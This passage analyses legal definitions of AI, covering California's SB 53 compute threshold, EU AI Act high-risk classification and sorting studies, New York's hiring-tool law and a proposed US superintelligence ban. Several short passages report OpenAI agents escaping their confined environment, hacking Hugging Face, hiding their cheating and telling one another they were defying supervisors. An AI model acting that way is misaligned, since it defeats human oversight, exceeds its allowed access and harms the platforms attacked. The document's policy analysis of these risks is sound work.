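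Maldonado lists three other ways to derive a model that needs less compute from one that needs more: quantization (storing the parameters with less precision), pruning (removing some of them) and sparse upcycling (rebuilding the model so that only parts of it run at a time). Under SB 53, these methods probably don't let the original developer avoid the threshold, because they all modify an existing model and the act adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. A quantized frontier model would therefore still be a frontier model. Distillation is different because it trains a new set of parameters, so the compute count starts over.

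The threshold excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many operations and will often answer a hard question better. Its training compute stays the same. For this reason, Epoch refused to infer the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores. A user with a large budget can also get better results from a model than its developer did when testing it.

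### A filter and a label

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 paper that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in the same year, but only as a first filter. They argued that compute is an easily measured early sign of which models deserve closer examination, and that this examination should determine what precautions a model needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on their work, also recommends compute mainly as an initial metric.

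The two sides are closer than they sound, because neither thinks that compute measures danger. They disagree about how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss. A threshold works as a filter if nearly all the models below it are harmless, even if most of the models above it are harmless too.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, defended the threshold in SB 1047 on this ground. In a 2024 letter quoted by SecurityWeek, he called it a clear way to exclude models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Developers had already tested the models available then for highly hazardous capabilities, which supported his claim. But those tests can't support the same claim about a model trained in 2026 with equally little compute and much better methods.

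McCandlish's disclosure therefore supports Hooker on the 10^26 threshold. If models that advance the frontier fall below the line, the filter misses some of the models it was meant to find. But a lower line could still work as a filter. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The right level is also easy to misjudge. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed 10^26 "above the frontier" in March 2025, a month after Grok 3 passed it.

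Lowering the threshold makes the label less accurate, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 200 models are dangerous. A high threshold covers 20 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and a low threshold covers 60, including all 5. If examining a model takes little effort, the low threshold is the better filter because it misses no dangerous models. A good filter is designed to catch many harmless models too, but a label that suggests danger would then be wrong about 55 of the 60, or 92 percent, compared with 80 percent under the high threshold. This problem is worse for "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" than for "frontier model", because the first term names the danger and has the lower threshold.

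There is little evidence about real harm. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their confined environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). 凤凰网 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold. He may be right, but he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, and a reporting threshold could just as well concern how much harm an incident did. The case is a clear example of under-inclusion if compute was the reason, but it is not evidence against the 10^26 threshold if the harm was too small to report.

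### The European presumption

The EU's rule is closer to the filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind, because a provider can rebut the presumption that a model above the compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities". Maldonado points out that Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed figure, so a provider can make its case by showing that its model is less capable than those models.

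GPT-4, for example, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. In 2023 it was probably the most capable model available, so the presumption would have been correct. A provider that released an equivalent model today could easily show that the model is far behind the best ones.

The EU can also correct the opposite error, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. SB 53 has no equivalent, so California would have to change the law to classify a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model.

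A relative definition also has a drawback, because a model can fall in rank without becoming less dangerous. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon when it was the best in the world can still do so after ten better models have appeared. For other kinds of harm, the danger may decline. If better models help programmers find and repair security flaws, an older model's hacking skills will be less useful.

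The Act deals with this only partly. To rebut the presumption, a provider must show that its model presents no systemic risk, but under the recitals that risk is inferred from capability, which is again measured against the most advanced models. A provider that proves its model is mediocre by current standards therefore has a strong argument, even if the model can do everything that worried regulators three years earlier.

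### Staying below the line

Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" that might encourage companies to stop just short of 10^26 operations, but it names no company that has done so. A developer planning a run of 1.008 × 10^26 operations could easily get below the threshold by cutting less than 5 percent of its training text.

The benefit would usually be small as well. A large company with one model above the line already has to publish a safety framework, so keeping its next model below the line would mostly spare it a transparency report. A company about to train its first frontier model has more to gain, because it could avoid being a frontier developer at all. But if its revenue is below $500 million, it would avoid only the lighter duties.

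Economists detect such behaviour by looking for clusters. If a tax starts at an income of $50,000 and unusually many people report $49,900, some of them are probably adjusting their income or their paperwork. The same test would work for AI models if anyone had precise figures. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.05 × 10^26 differ by only about 10 percent. Outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, so nobody can use them to tell which side of the 10^26 line either model is on.

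Anthropic is unlikely to have kept its compute low to avoid the threshold, though its figures fit that explanation. Some of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and a company that only wanted to stay below the threshold would have no reason to go that far under it. McCandlish has an interest in how the figures look, since needing less compute than rivals reflects well on Anthropic. But a company avoiding the law would be unlikely to publish those figures and ask the state for a lower threshold, as Anthropic has done. The threshold it requested is ten times lower, and McCandlish expects that this would affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

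### Which models are at the frontier

Sexton's memo uses "frontier" in its ordinary sense, for the most advanced current models, and in May 2026 it listed seven: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The list left out Grok 3, which was only 15 months old, but included xAI's newer Grok 4.3.

Grok 3 is still a frontier model under SB 53's definition, and Claude Opus 4.7 may not be. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 are below 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. If he is right, the definition includes the outdated model but not the advanced one. Even if he is wrong about Opus 4.7, the definition can exclude advanced models, because McCandlish confirmed that some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less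 than 10^26 operations.

So "frontier" was a fair description of the models above 10^26 in early 2025, when Grok 3 was the only known one. It is now only a rough description. Someone who relies on it will overrate some models that the act covers and may wrongly assume that the models the act leaves out are less advanced.

The mismatch will probably grow if the threshold stays the same, because old models keep the label. If Epoch's median forecast is right and there are still about seven leading models in 2030, at most 3 percent of the 235 models above the threshold will be at the frontier in the ordinary sense. Even in the conservative scenario, with 61 models above the threshold, the share would be at most 11 percent.

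## What happens when people sort systems by a legal definition

Anyone who has the figures for a training run will calculate nearly the same operation count. People may disagree about whether a piece of hiring software has a listed use and whether an exemption covers it, because both questions require judgment. A reviewer can test for this before a law passes by giving several people the definition and the same real cases, and asking them to sort the cases independently. The reviewer then records how often they agree, what the definition wrongly includes (over-inclusion) and what it wrongly excludes (under-inclusion).

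### The wetlands test of 1991

Early in his presidency, George H. W. Bush endorsed a policy of "no net loss" of wetlands. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the continental United States had already lost more than half of its 200 million acres of wetlands. In August 1991, his administration proposed a narrower definition to satisfy businesses and landowners who thought the existing one was too broad. Under the proposal, land would count as a wetland only if inspectors documented specific signs in its soil, water and vegetation.

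Federal and state agencies tested the draft on real sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Assail Proposed Rules for Wetlands* reports the results. In one Army Corps of Engineers division along the Missouri River, the draft might have cut the 9 million acres of protected wetlands by a third. A report from the St. Paul district warned that most wetlands there would be "incorrectly mapped as non-wetland". In West Virginia, none of the 18 sites evaluators visited would have qualified as wetlands.

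By the Missouri estimate, three million acres would have stopped counting as wetlands without anyone draining them, and a developer who then drained them would have caused no "loss of wetlands". The pledge would have sounded as good as before while protecting much less land, which is how a persuasive definition works.

If the 18 West Virginia sites were a random sample, finding none that qualified is compatible with up to about 15 percent of the state's wetlands qualifying. The true share could be even higher if the evaluators deliberately picked difficult sites. But the tests in different regions all pointed the same way.

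The field tests put the proposal in doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Aides Said to Rethink Wetlands Policy Changes* reported that White House officials said the policy was "all under review" and that internal agency summaries called it "scientifically unsound" and "unworkable". The administration never adopted the proposal, and the agencies went back to a 1987 manual.

Edward Schiappa, who holds that virtually all new definitions are persuasive, analysed the dispute in a 1996 chapter. He argued that people should ask which definition of a wetland to adopt, and for whose purposes, instead of what a wetland really is. Field tests can't answer that question, but they do show which land each definition would exclude. Supporters could describe the new definition as a technical correction until the tests, after which they had to defend leaving out particular marshes.

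### Agreement beyond chance

Sorters will agree on some cases by luck, especially if nearly all the cases belong to one class. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose two lawyers separately sort the same 100 AI systems:

| | Lawyer B: high-risk | Lawyer B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: high-risk | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Lawyer A: not high-risk | 5 | 70 | 75 |
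| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 systems, so the observed agreement is 0.85. If each lawyer had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed on

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65

of the systems. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61, so these lawyers fall just short of that even though they agree on 85 percent of the systems.

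Kappa also depends on how common each class is. If both lawyers had called half of the systems high-risk and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70. A reviewer should therefore publish the whole table. The 15 disputed systems are more useful to a drafter than kappa because they show which words need revising. Kappa measures only agreement, so two lawyers who misread the law in the same way will score 1.

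### How many systems are high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI checked this estimate against 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. Using the drafts then under negotiation, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classifies 18 percent of the systems as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The analysts couldn't classify the other 40 percent, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

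Some business functions were easy to sort. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven out of ten were unclear. The analysts didn't know, for example, whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering is acting "on behalf of" the police. They also couldn't tell whether software is a safety component if a backup would prevent any harm if the software failed.

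appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt. But in its discussions with the European institutions, it learned that most of the unclear systems could fall into the lower class. The people writing the definition and the people who would have to apply it apparently read it differently, and a sorting exercise can reveal this while there is still time to change the text. The final Act also added the exemption for harmless systems, which the analysts did not consider.

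A larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, followed in 2026. Researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models sorted each use by majority vote, and two people reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, they classed 142 (25.4 percent) as high-risk and 270 (48.3 percent) as low-risk. The remaining 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

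The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's estimate. This doesn't follow, because the Commission estimated a share of *applications*, whereas the institute counted *startups* and classed each one by its riskiest use. The startups had about 3.9 uses each. If every use had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use would be

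1 − 0.93^3.9 ≈ 0.25.

A rate of 7 percent per application, well within the Commission's range, could produce the institute's result. The true rate is probably higher, since a company that makes one hiring tool is likely to make another. But the reviewers didn't check whether any use qualified for the exemption, and any exempt uses would lower the figure. The Commission may have been wrong, but this study can't show that it was.

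### Language models and experts as sorters

The five language models matched the reviewers' final label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6 percent, and the published results table gives a kappa of about 0.84. This agreement may be inflated because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. Comparing labels that the two reviewers chose before seeing the models' answer or talking to each other would be a fairer test of the definition.

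The models' errors also mostly overstated risk. They classified 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower class and moved none up into the high-risk class. Without this review, the high-risk share would have been 35 percent instead of 25.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language-model system sorted scenarios written for the benchmark and had an F1 score of 0.85 on the high-risk class. F1 combines the share of the system's high-risk labels that were correct with the share of high-risk scenarios it found. The researchers attribute the result to the Act's explicit rules. The scenarios probably helped too, because people who write an example of a high-risk system tend to make it a clear one. By contrast, the appliedAI Institute's difficult cases came from real websites, which often left out the relevant facts.

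Human experts don't agree perfectly either. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated whether each excerpt of technical documentation complied with the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and the researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories and reached 0.69 on a version of kappa for several raters. They agreed most on documentation duties (0.73) and least on requirements aimed at AI-specific risks (0.61), which took more expert judgment.

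Both exercises concern what a high-risk system must do, not which systems are high-risk. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) comes closer to the second question. Its researchers asked AI ethics experts, each working alone, to rate the risk levels that a software tool had assigned to two open-source systems, one of which ranks CVs. They deliberately left the experts' differences unreconciled because agreement was one of the things they wanted to measure. That is the right design, but two systems are far too few to estimate how often experts agree on whether a system is high-risk.

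Most of the people who will do the sorting are not lawyers. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company use an online questionnaire to classify AI systems from their own work. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws cover the system and require a third-party check. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws.

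An earlier group of 11 employees struggled with "safety component", partly because the EU's machinery rules define the same term differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing. The omnibus has since changed the AI Act's definition, so some of these difficulties may no longer arise. Each person classified a different system, so Schnitzer and colleagues could learn where people got stuck but not how often two people would classify the same system the same way.

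### Vagueness and hidden evaluation

A condition is vague if it has borderline cases, and evaluative if applying it requires judging what is good, bad or acceptable. "Near the river" is vague, but people with the same values can still disagree about whether a house is near the river. "Acceptably close to the river" is vague and also requires a value judgment.

Definitions of wetlands have been both vague and value-laden. Scientists who drew up a federal classification in 1976, quoted in the National Research Council's *Wetlands* (1995), wrote that no single definition was indisputable because the gradation from dry land to water is continuous. A year earlier, the Army Corps of Engineers had openly included a value judgment in a proposed definition, calling wetlands "environmentally vital areas" and discouraging their unnecessary destruction as contrary to the public interest.

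The word "wetland" seems to have started as a euphemism for "swamp", according to the National Research Council. In 1849 Congress gave Louisiana its swamps because they were "unfit for cultivation", so that the state could drain them. The land was much the same in 1975, but by then it was judged worth keeping.

People may disagree about how to sort a system for reasons other than their values. They may have too few facts, as with the startup whose battery software the appliedAI Institute couldn't classify without knowing where customers used it. They may misunderstand the law, or the boundary may be vague. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the Act's criteria are often abstract and depend on further evaluation, which leaves part of the assessment to providers and deployers. The term "significant risk" in the exemption is the obvious place to look for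 the influence of values.

A reviewer can separate the causes by giving all the sorters a full description of each system and asking them beforehand a few questions about how strictly they think governments should regulate AI. If supporters of strict rules call 60 percent of the borderline systems high-risk and opponents call only 30 percent high-risk, the sorters' values are probably influencing how they apply the definition. If both groups call about 45 percent high-risk but members of each group still disagree with one another just as much, vagueness is the better explanation.

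Agreement doesn't rule out a hidden value judgment either. Even if everyone agreed that software for assessing creditworthiness has a listed use, giving a kappa of 1 on that question, the label "high-risk" could still mislead readers. Detecting that takes experiments on readers.

### Two borderline systems

The European Commission has tried to settle some borderline cases in advance. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and invited feedback until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version, which may treat some cases differently.

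The draft puts great weight on a system's intended purpose, which means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The appliedAI Institute gives shift-planning software as an example of a system that could go either way. Under Article 6, the analysis runs as follows:

1. The software learns from data to produce a schedule, so it is an AI system.
2. It has no safety role in a regulated product, so the product route doesn't apply.
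3. The employment section of Annex III includes allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that only predicts how many customers will come on Saturday and sets the number of staff to match doesn't do this. Software that gives the Saturday shifts to the employees with the best sales records does.
4. The version that uses sales records evaluates individual employees, which is profiling, so the exemption isn't available.

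Now suppose the software accepts any staff data a manager uploads. The provider forbids using personal traits in its terms of service, but its brochure advertises that the software will "put your best people on your busiest days". Under the draft guidelines, excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes that use, so this software would probably be high-risk. Someone who reads only the terms and someone who reads the brochure would sort it differently, even though neither has made a value judgment or had to interpret a vague word.

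A chatbot that offers emotional support is harder to classify. One EU member state asked whether such chatbots should be high-risk, and the European Commission discusses them in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the Annex III list.

1. The chatbot is an AI system.
2. If its provider markets it as a treatment for depression, it is probably a medical device. It is then high-risk if the rules on medical devices require a third-party check. If the provider markets it for general wellbeing, this route probably doesn't apply.
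3. Most such chatbots have no use on the Annex III list. An exception is a chatbot that recognises emotions, for example from the user's voice, because emotion recognition is listed.
4. A chatbot with no listed use doesn't need an exemption, so a text-only wellbeing chatbot is not high-risk.

Many people would call this chatbot riskier than the shift planner, since a user in a mental health crisis may rely on its advice. This makes it a good candidate for under-inclusion. The Commission replied that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation may cover the worst chatbots and that transparency duties may reduce other risks. It decided to collect more evidence before changing the list. That is defensible, but it means a system can be classed as "not high-risk" while the Commission is still assessing its risk.

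### Do recorded harms match the list?

In the same review, the Commission made a rare attempt to compare the list with real harm. It examined 3,791 incidents that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news reports. Almost half were outside the AI Act or already covered by other EU laws. About 10 percent involved regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.

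The Commission examined about 30 percent of the incidents more closely. Two-thirds of these involved prohibited practices or something similar, and the other third, roughly 380 incidents, probably belonged to one of the areas in Annex III. A "substantial portion" of the 380 matched a specific listed use, such as scanning CVs or flagging housing benefit recipients for fraud. But a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, which fit the area of democratic processes.

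The Commission avoided exact figures because the database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident precisely. It also judged some incidents, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offences, less serious than the listed uses. It proposed no changes to Annex III.

Incident counts alone can't show whether listed uses are more harmful than others, because the number of systems of each kind also matters. In an invented example, 1,000 listed systems cause 40 incidents and 19,000 unlisted systems cause 60. Unlisted systems cause most of the incidents, but listed systems cause about 13 times as many per system.

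The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* allows another rough version of this comparison. It used a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and the model put 26 percent of the incidents in the high-risk class and 5 percent in the prohibited class. If high-risk systems are 15 percent of all applications, the top of the Commission's range, they cause incidents at about twice the rate of other systems. If they are 5 percent, the rate is nearly seven times as high. If they are 25 percent, as they would be if the appliedAI Institute's figure held for applications, the difference almost disappears. Nobody has measured this share well, so the comparison can't establish whether the list picks out the harmful uses.

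The 26 percent figure is also uncertain. It was 35 percent in an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The researchers report that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but this is reassuring only if experts often agree.

The databases can also miscount incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor can count one event twice if news articles about it appear more than four days apart, and that many harms never get reported. The missing reports probably matter more for Annex III. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved. If so, the incident data understate the harm from some of the uses that most worried European legislators.

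### When employers sort themselves

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year for race and gender bias, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool generally meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

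Suppose an employer gives a program's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and references 25 percent. The law applies, but it normally wouldn't if the employer moved 10 points from the score to the interview. The boundary is clear enough that two lawyers who knew the weights would almost always agree, but only the employer knows them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers point out that one can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a report may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist anyone.

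The city's enforcement agency also had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a statement by New York's state comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller audited the agency's work and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective".

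The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the agency had reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible ones, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If those 17 were all at different companies and included the agency's one, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 15, so kappa is only 0.06. The definition probably didn't cause the disagreement, since the auditors may just have looked harder. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

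The EU's rules also let providers classify their own systems, but providers must document and register the systems they claim are exempt, so a regulator can find and check those claims. A provider that decides its system has no listed use doesn't have to register it, and the maker of the shift planner could reach that conclusion from its own terms of service.

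## A review procedure, applied to a proposed ban on superintelligence

Once a law is in force, each provider or employer applies the definitions on its own, and regulators have trouble finding the mistakes. A legislature can correct a definition much more easily before it votes on the law. Several official bodies already check definitions, but they mostly examine what a label covers and pay little attention to its connotations.

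### Who checks definitions now

In Congress and in California, lawyers in an office of legislative counsel turn members' ideas into bills. For example, a March 2026 bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) is still stamped "Senate Legislative Counsel Draft Copy". These lawyers may well warn members about misleading labels, but their advice is normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often they give such warnings.

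Committee staff then explain the bill to members, though their examples can be wrong. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, was probably a wrong example for SB 53. In the EU, the Commission estimated in its impact assessment how many AI applications would be high-risk, which is a check on scope.

After enactment, California's Department of Technology takes over with a yearly review. Its first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, and it doesn't appear to have published one yet. This review comes closest to examining a label, but the department only checks that the conditions still fit the word "frontier" and doesn't consider whether the word suits the law.

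The European Commission can change more on its own. Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses to Annex III or remove them, Article 51(3) requires it to adjust the compute threshold when technology makes it outdated, and Article 112 requires it to review the list every year. So far the Commission has changed neither the list nor the threshold. None of these powers covers the labels, so if the Commission decided that "high-risk" misled people, it would have to ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

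### Seven checks in order

No legislature seems to combine checks on the text, the systems and the readers. The table sets out a proposed sequence for doing so. Its costs and cut-offs are rough judgments that a reviewer may have good reasons to change.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Rough cost | When to redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | Replaces the label with a nonsense word throughout | An hour or two | A duty changes, or no stated reason for the law remains |
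| 2. Missing premise | Writes out the factual claim that links the conditions to the duties | Half a day | The sponsors won't defend the claim, or it is plainly false for part of what the law covers |
| 3. Misplaced duties | Looks for obligations inside the definitions | An hour or two | Any obligation turns up there |
| 4. Sources | Finds out where the word and any number came from | Two or three days | The law keeps the word but drops a condition that justified it, or nobody can explain the number |
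| 5. Count | Estimates how many systems meet the conditions now and in three years | Days with public data, weeks without | The count is far from what the sponsors told members |
| 6. Sorting | Has five people classify 40 real systems independently | About 33 hours of work | The sorters split on more than a tenth of the systems, or include many harmless ones |
| 7. Readers | Compares the label with a neutral one in a survey experiment | Two weeks and about $6,000 for participants | The label gives false beliefs to people who have read the definition |

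The sorting estimate assumes ten minutes per system, and the survey estimate assumes four groups of 1,560 people at a dollar each. The cheap checks come first because they may lead to changes in the definition, which would make a survey of the old wording outdated. After any redraft, the reviewer should repeat the first three checks.

The cut-offs should also depend on the law's consequences for people who fall under the definition. If the only duty is a yearly report, a company in doubt can file one and lose little, but if the penalty is prison, even a few disputed cases may be too many.

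### A ban with two definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress and that violators could get up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

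The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. Two are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

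Finally, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

### What the wording shows

Let a *norb* be whatever the bill calls artificial superintelligence. The ban still works after the substitution:

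a system is banned if it is a norb or has at least one norb precursor characteristic.

Any system that beats people at most cognitive tasks could surely deceive some of them, so practically every system that meets the definition of superintelligence also has a precursor trait. The definition therefore adds almost nothing to the ban, whose scope depends almost entirely on the list of precursors. A more accurate title would refer to AI that can hack, deceive or do AI research.

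The second part of the definition of superintelligence survives the substitution well. "Able to carry out the destruction of humanity" describes a harm, so nobody needs the word "superintelligence" to see why a legislature might object. The first part describes only ability, and it needs a premise:

*Systems that beat people at most cognitive tasks are so likely to escape human control that nobody should build them.*

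The precursor clause needs a different and more demanding one:

*Any system with one of the six traits is so dangerous, or brings superintelligence so close, that possessing it should be illegal.*

The sponsors defend the first premise much more than the second. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill's announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the target as "machines humans cannot control". In Grabien's television clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. But the first part of the definition doesn't test for control, so a system that beat everyone at most tasks would be a superintelligence even if people could easily switch it off.

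It also leaves "human" unspecified. If a typical adult scores 40 on a test, a specialist scores 80 and a model scores 60, the model exceeds human performance when the standard is the adult but not when it is the specialist. "Most domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. A model that wins at eight of twelve tasks wins at most tasks, but if all eight are in one domain and the other four are split between two more, it leads in only one of three domains. The word "or" may mean that either count is enough.

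The bill passes the check for misplaced duties because the prohibition and the list of traits are in separate provisions. The phrase "could lead to" is a problem, though. If the six traits are only examples, a court would have to decide what else could lead to superintelligence, and larger computer memories might qualify. If the list is complete, the drafter could delete the phrase, which puts a reason for the ban inside a definition.

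### Where the word and the number came from

According to Roll Call, "superintelligence" generally refers to theoretical AI that would surpass artificial general intelligence, which would itself equal human reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 definition requires an intellect to *greatly* exceed human cognitive performance in *virtually all* domains of interest. The bill sets a lower threshold for the same term, requiring only that a system exceed human performance in most of those domains.

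The drafters seem to have raised the threshold for superintelligence slightly in September. Sanders and Casar's summary for the 3 September announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the words "match or exceed" and "a broad range of domains or tasks". Under that wording, a system that only equalled people would have counted as a superintelligence. Accounts of the bill from 23 September onwards use "exceeds" or "beats". This change brings the definition closer to ordinary usage, but it matters little in practice if the precursor clause also covers systems that only equal people.

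The idea of a ban goes back to a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, quoted in Sanders's data center bill, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, along with strong public support. The 2026 ban keeps the prohibition but has no such condition for ending it. Marcus (2026) objects to this omission in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He accepts that the country may need a pause of several years and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

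The threshold for "advanced" AI matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though that doesn't prove the drafters copied it. A 2025 Senate bill set the threshold for an "advanced artificial intelligence system" ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket's summary. That bill counted a system as deployed only once it was available outside the developer's custody, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Sanders-Casar ban also covers internal use. A member who reads the ban with the older bill's definitions of "advanced" and "deploy" in mind would therefore underestimate its scope. A reviewer should ask the sponsors why they chose the lower threshold.

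### Does the ban cover today's AI?

Reason argues that it does, relying mostly on the sponsors' own words. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. It grants that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "greatly" does not qualify "automate".

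A press release isn't a legal finding, and "automate" could mean automating the whole research process, which would be much harder to show. The other traits are easier to show. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. It would be hard to argue that those agents couldn't hack or deceive, so the critics are almost certainly right that the ban would cover some existing AI.

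Whether this is a fault in the policy depends on how dangerous those systems are. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Someone who believes this has good reason to stop both present and future systems.

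The sponsors haven't hidden the precursor clause either, since Casar drew attention to it when they introduced the bill. But the title suggests that the ban applies to machines nobody has built yet. Members who accept the case against those machines may not realise that they also need a case against current machines.

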